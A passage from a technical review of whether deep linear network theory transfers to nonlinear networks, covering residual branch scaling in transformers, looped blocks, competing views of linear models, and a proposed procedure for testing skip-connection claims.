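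The theory covers training only up to the first escape from the saddle, and it applies only when Γ is above zero. A parity of two or more inputs has no linear correlation with any of them, so Γ is zero for the parity task on which Nam and colleagues tested their model. With one output, the network leaves the saddle only once, and all the teacher's features grow together. The theorem does not cover networks with skip connections.

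### Branch scales in transformers

The linear theory's predictions about branch scales are easier to check in large networks, because engineers can sweep the learning rate at several depths and see whether the best value changes. The 1/√L scaling that suits one-layer linear blocks failed this check on the transformers in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*. The rule for longer blocks, which combines a branch scale of 1/L with a matching learning-rate adjustment, passed it and gave comparable validation losses at all depths tested.

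Two other studies support scaling by 1/L. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that it worked for several optimisers at depths from 3 to 192 layers. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) derives it from bounds on how sharply the loss can change, without assumptions about the starting weights. In GPT-2 networks trained with the optimisers Muon and MOGA, one learning rate was best from depth 2 to depth 128. The paper also found stable learning rates in residual image networks of 8 to 32 blocks.

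Networks that apply one block N times need a residual multiplier of 1/N, where separate layers would need only 1/√N. *Loop-μP* (2026) explains that the contributions of separate random layers point in unrelated directions, while those of a repeated block align. A linear calculation gives the same answer. In a very wide network of 100 layers of the form I + βA, with β = 0.1, the squared length of the signal grows by a factor of 2.7 if each layer has its own random matrix A, and by a factor of about 19 million if all the layers share one. Reducing β to 0.01 lowers the shared-matrix factor to 2.3.

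*Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025) provides contrary evidence. It compared branch scales of 1 and 1/(2L) in transformers with L layers, along with a variant that also shrinks the skip. With the paper's own optimiser, the best learning rate stayed near 0.25 in every case. That optimiser sets the size of its updates differently, so the need for a particular branch scale appears to depend on the optimiser as well as the network.

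A linear model can be a good guide to branch scales if its blocks have the same structure as the real network's. A linear network with two-layer blocks would have shown that the scaling rule for one-layer blocks does not suit transformers.

### Three views of linear models

Nam and colleagues take the strongest position in favour of linear models. They want researchers to prioritize the dynamics of layered structure over nonlinear activations until the limits of layered linear models are fully explored. They discuss four phenomena as consequences of layers speeding up or slowing one another's learning: sudden gains in ability, neural collapse, lazy and rich training, and grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data.

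The evidence that results from deep linear networks carry over to nonlinear ones is strongest for the timing of learning. In the parity and saddle experiments, a linear equation with very few fitted constants predicted when a nonlinear network would learn. The evidence is weaker for the shape of the loss surface, where the slightest nonlinearity in the activation changes the result. Even for timing, a learning curve can match the linear prediction for another reason, as in the proton-structure network.

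Simon and colleagues give linear models a smaller role. They see a "mechanics" of learning emerging from five kinds of work: solvable settings, simplifying limits, empirical laws, theories of training settings such as the learning rate, and behaviours that recur across systems. Deep linear networks belong to the first kind, alongside kernel regression (a method with fixed features) and models whose output depends on a few directions of the input. They think a good theory should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble, meaning explicit about what it cannot describe. Linear networks easily meet the mathematical standard but are not comprehensive, because they leave out nonlinear features.

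Critics doubt how much of the linear theory matters for real networks. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) calls the linear setting instructive but notes that nobody yet understands whether its insights into generalization transfer to nonlinear networks. It adds that even for linear networks, no one has rigorously proved the conditions under which the strongest modes train first. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* objects that earlier theories of depth justified their rules only on toy blocks. The disagreement over branch scales partly supports this objection.

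*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) argues that linear networks have basic properties that limit how well they can imitate deep learning, and offers a richer solvable model. Its tree tensor networks multiply inputs together, so the output is linear in each input separately but not in all of them together. The simplest example is f(x, y) = xy. If 1 stands for "on" and −1 for "off", −xy computes whether exactly one of two inputs is on, which no linear network can do. A tree without branches reduces to a deep linear network.

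*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) solves a linear network exactly, extends the theory to nonlinear networks, and then tests it outside its assumptions. The main qualitative predictions still held, but the paper lists deep nonlinear networks as a case its theory does not easily cover.

### A procedure for checking a transfer

Some linear results carry over to nonlinear networks and others do not, so each one needs its own test. Each of the five steps below has a precedent in published work, but the sequence is a suggestion, not an established protocol.

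| Step | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Name the mechanism that produces the result in the linear network | Nam and colleagues trace four phenomena to feedback between layers |
| Add the nonlinearity gradually | Yun and colleagues' 2018 theorem allows slopes of 1 + ε and 1 |
| Intervene on the mechanism | Orhan and Pitkow changed the start, the skips and the biases |
| Predict without refitting | Rawal and DeWeese fitted one constant and predicted the other cases |
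| State the range | Simon and colleagues ask for theories that are explicit about their limits |

The claim that a skip around one layer helps only by giving training a better starting point relies on the change of variables W = I + A. In a nonlinear network, this change of variables requires the network to add the skip before it applies the activation h. The argument therefore covers h(x + Ax), where the skip is inside the activation, but not x + h(Ax), where the skip goes around it.

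To move gradually from a linear network (δ = 0) to a ReLU network (δ = 1), let the activation h(z) equal z for positive z and (1 − δ)z for negative z. If the skip is inside the activation, the residual network is identical to a plain network initialized at I + A for every δ. If the skip goes around the activation, the two differ once δ is above 0. For non-negative inputs x and small A, the plain layer outputs x + Ax, and the residual layer adds δ times the absolute values of the negative entries of Ax. The linear claim should therefore fail gradually as δ grows, and a sudden failure near δ = 0 would suggest a mistake in the code.

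The intervention has to change the initialization, and the better way is to start the plain network at I + A, which gives it the residual network's advantage. Subtracting the identity from a residual network does not work, because no weights can cancel a skip connection around a ReLU. Orhan and Pitkow did not run the I + A comparison. The nearest published equivalent is the "looks linear" initialization of Balduzzi and colleagues.

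The predictions contain no constants to fit. For a skip inside the activation, the two loss curves should coincide at every step and every δ, apart from rounding errors. For a skip around the activation, the claim implies that the identity-start plain network trains as well as the residual one. To test this fairly, the experimenter should choose the depths, learning-rate range and number of seeds in advance, use them for both networks, and measure test error as well as training accuracy. If the gap at δ = 1 is clearly larger than the spread between seeds, the claim fails for ReLU networks.

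The claim carries over exactly to nonlinear networks with the skip inside the activation, for any activation, depth or data set, under the same conditions on the optimiser and weight decay as in a linear network. It remains open for networks with the skip around the activation. Dense orthogonal skips did better than identity skips, which counts against the claim, but the advantage was slight. An experiment with an altered initialisation also seemed to refute the claim, but that initialisation did not reproduce a plain network's.
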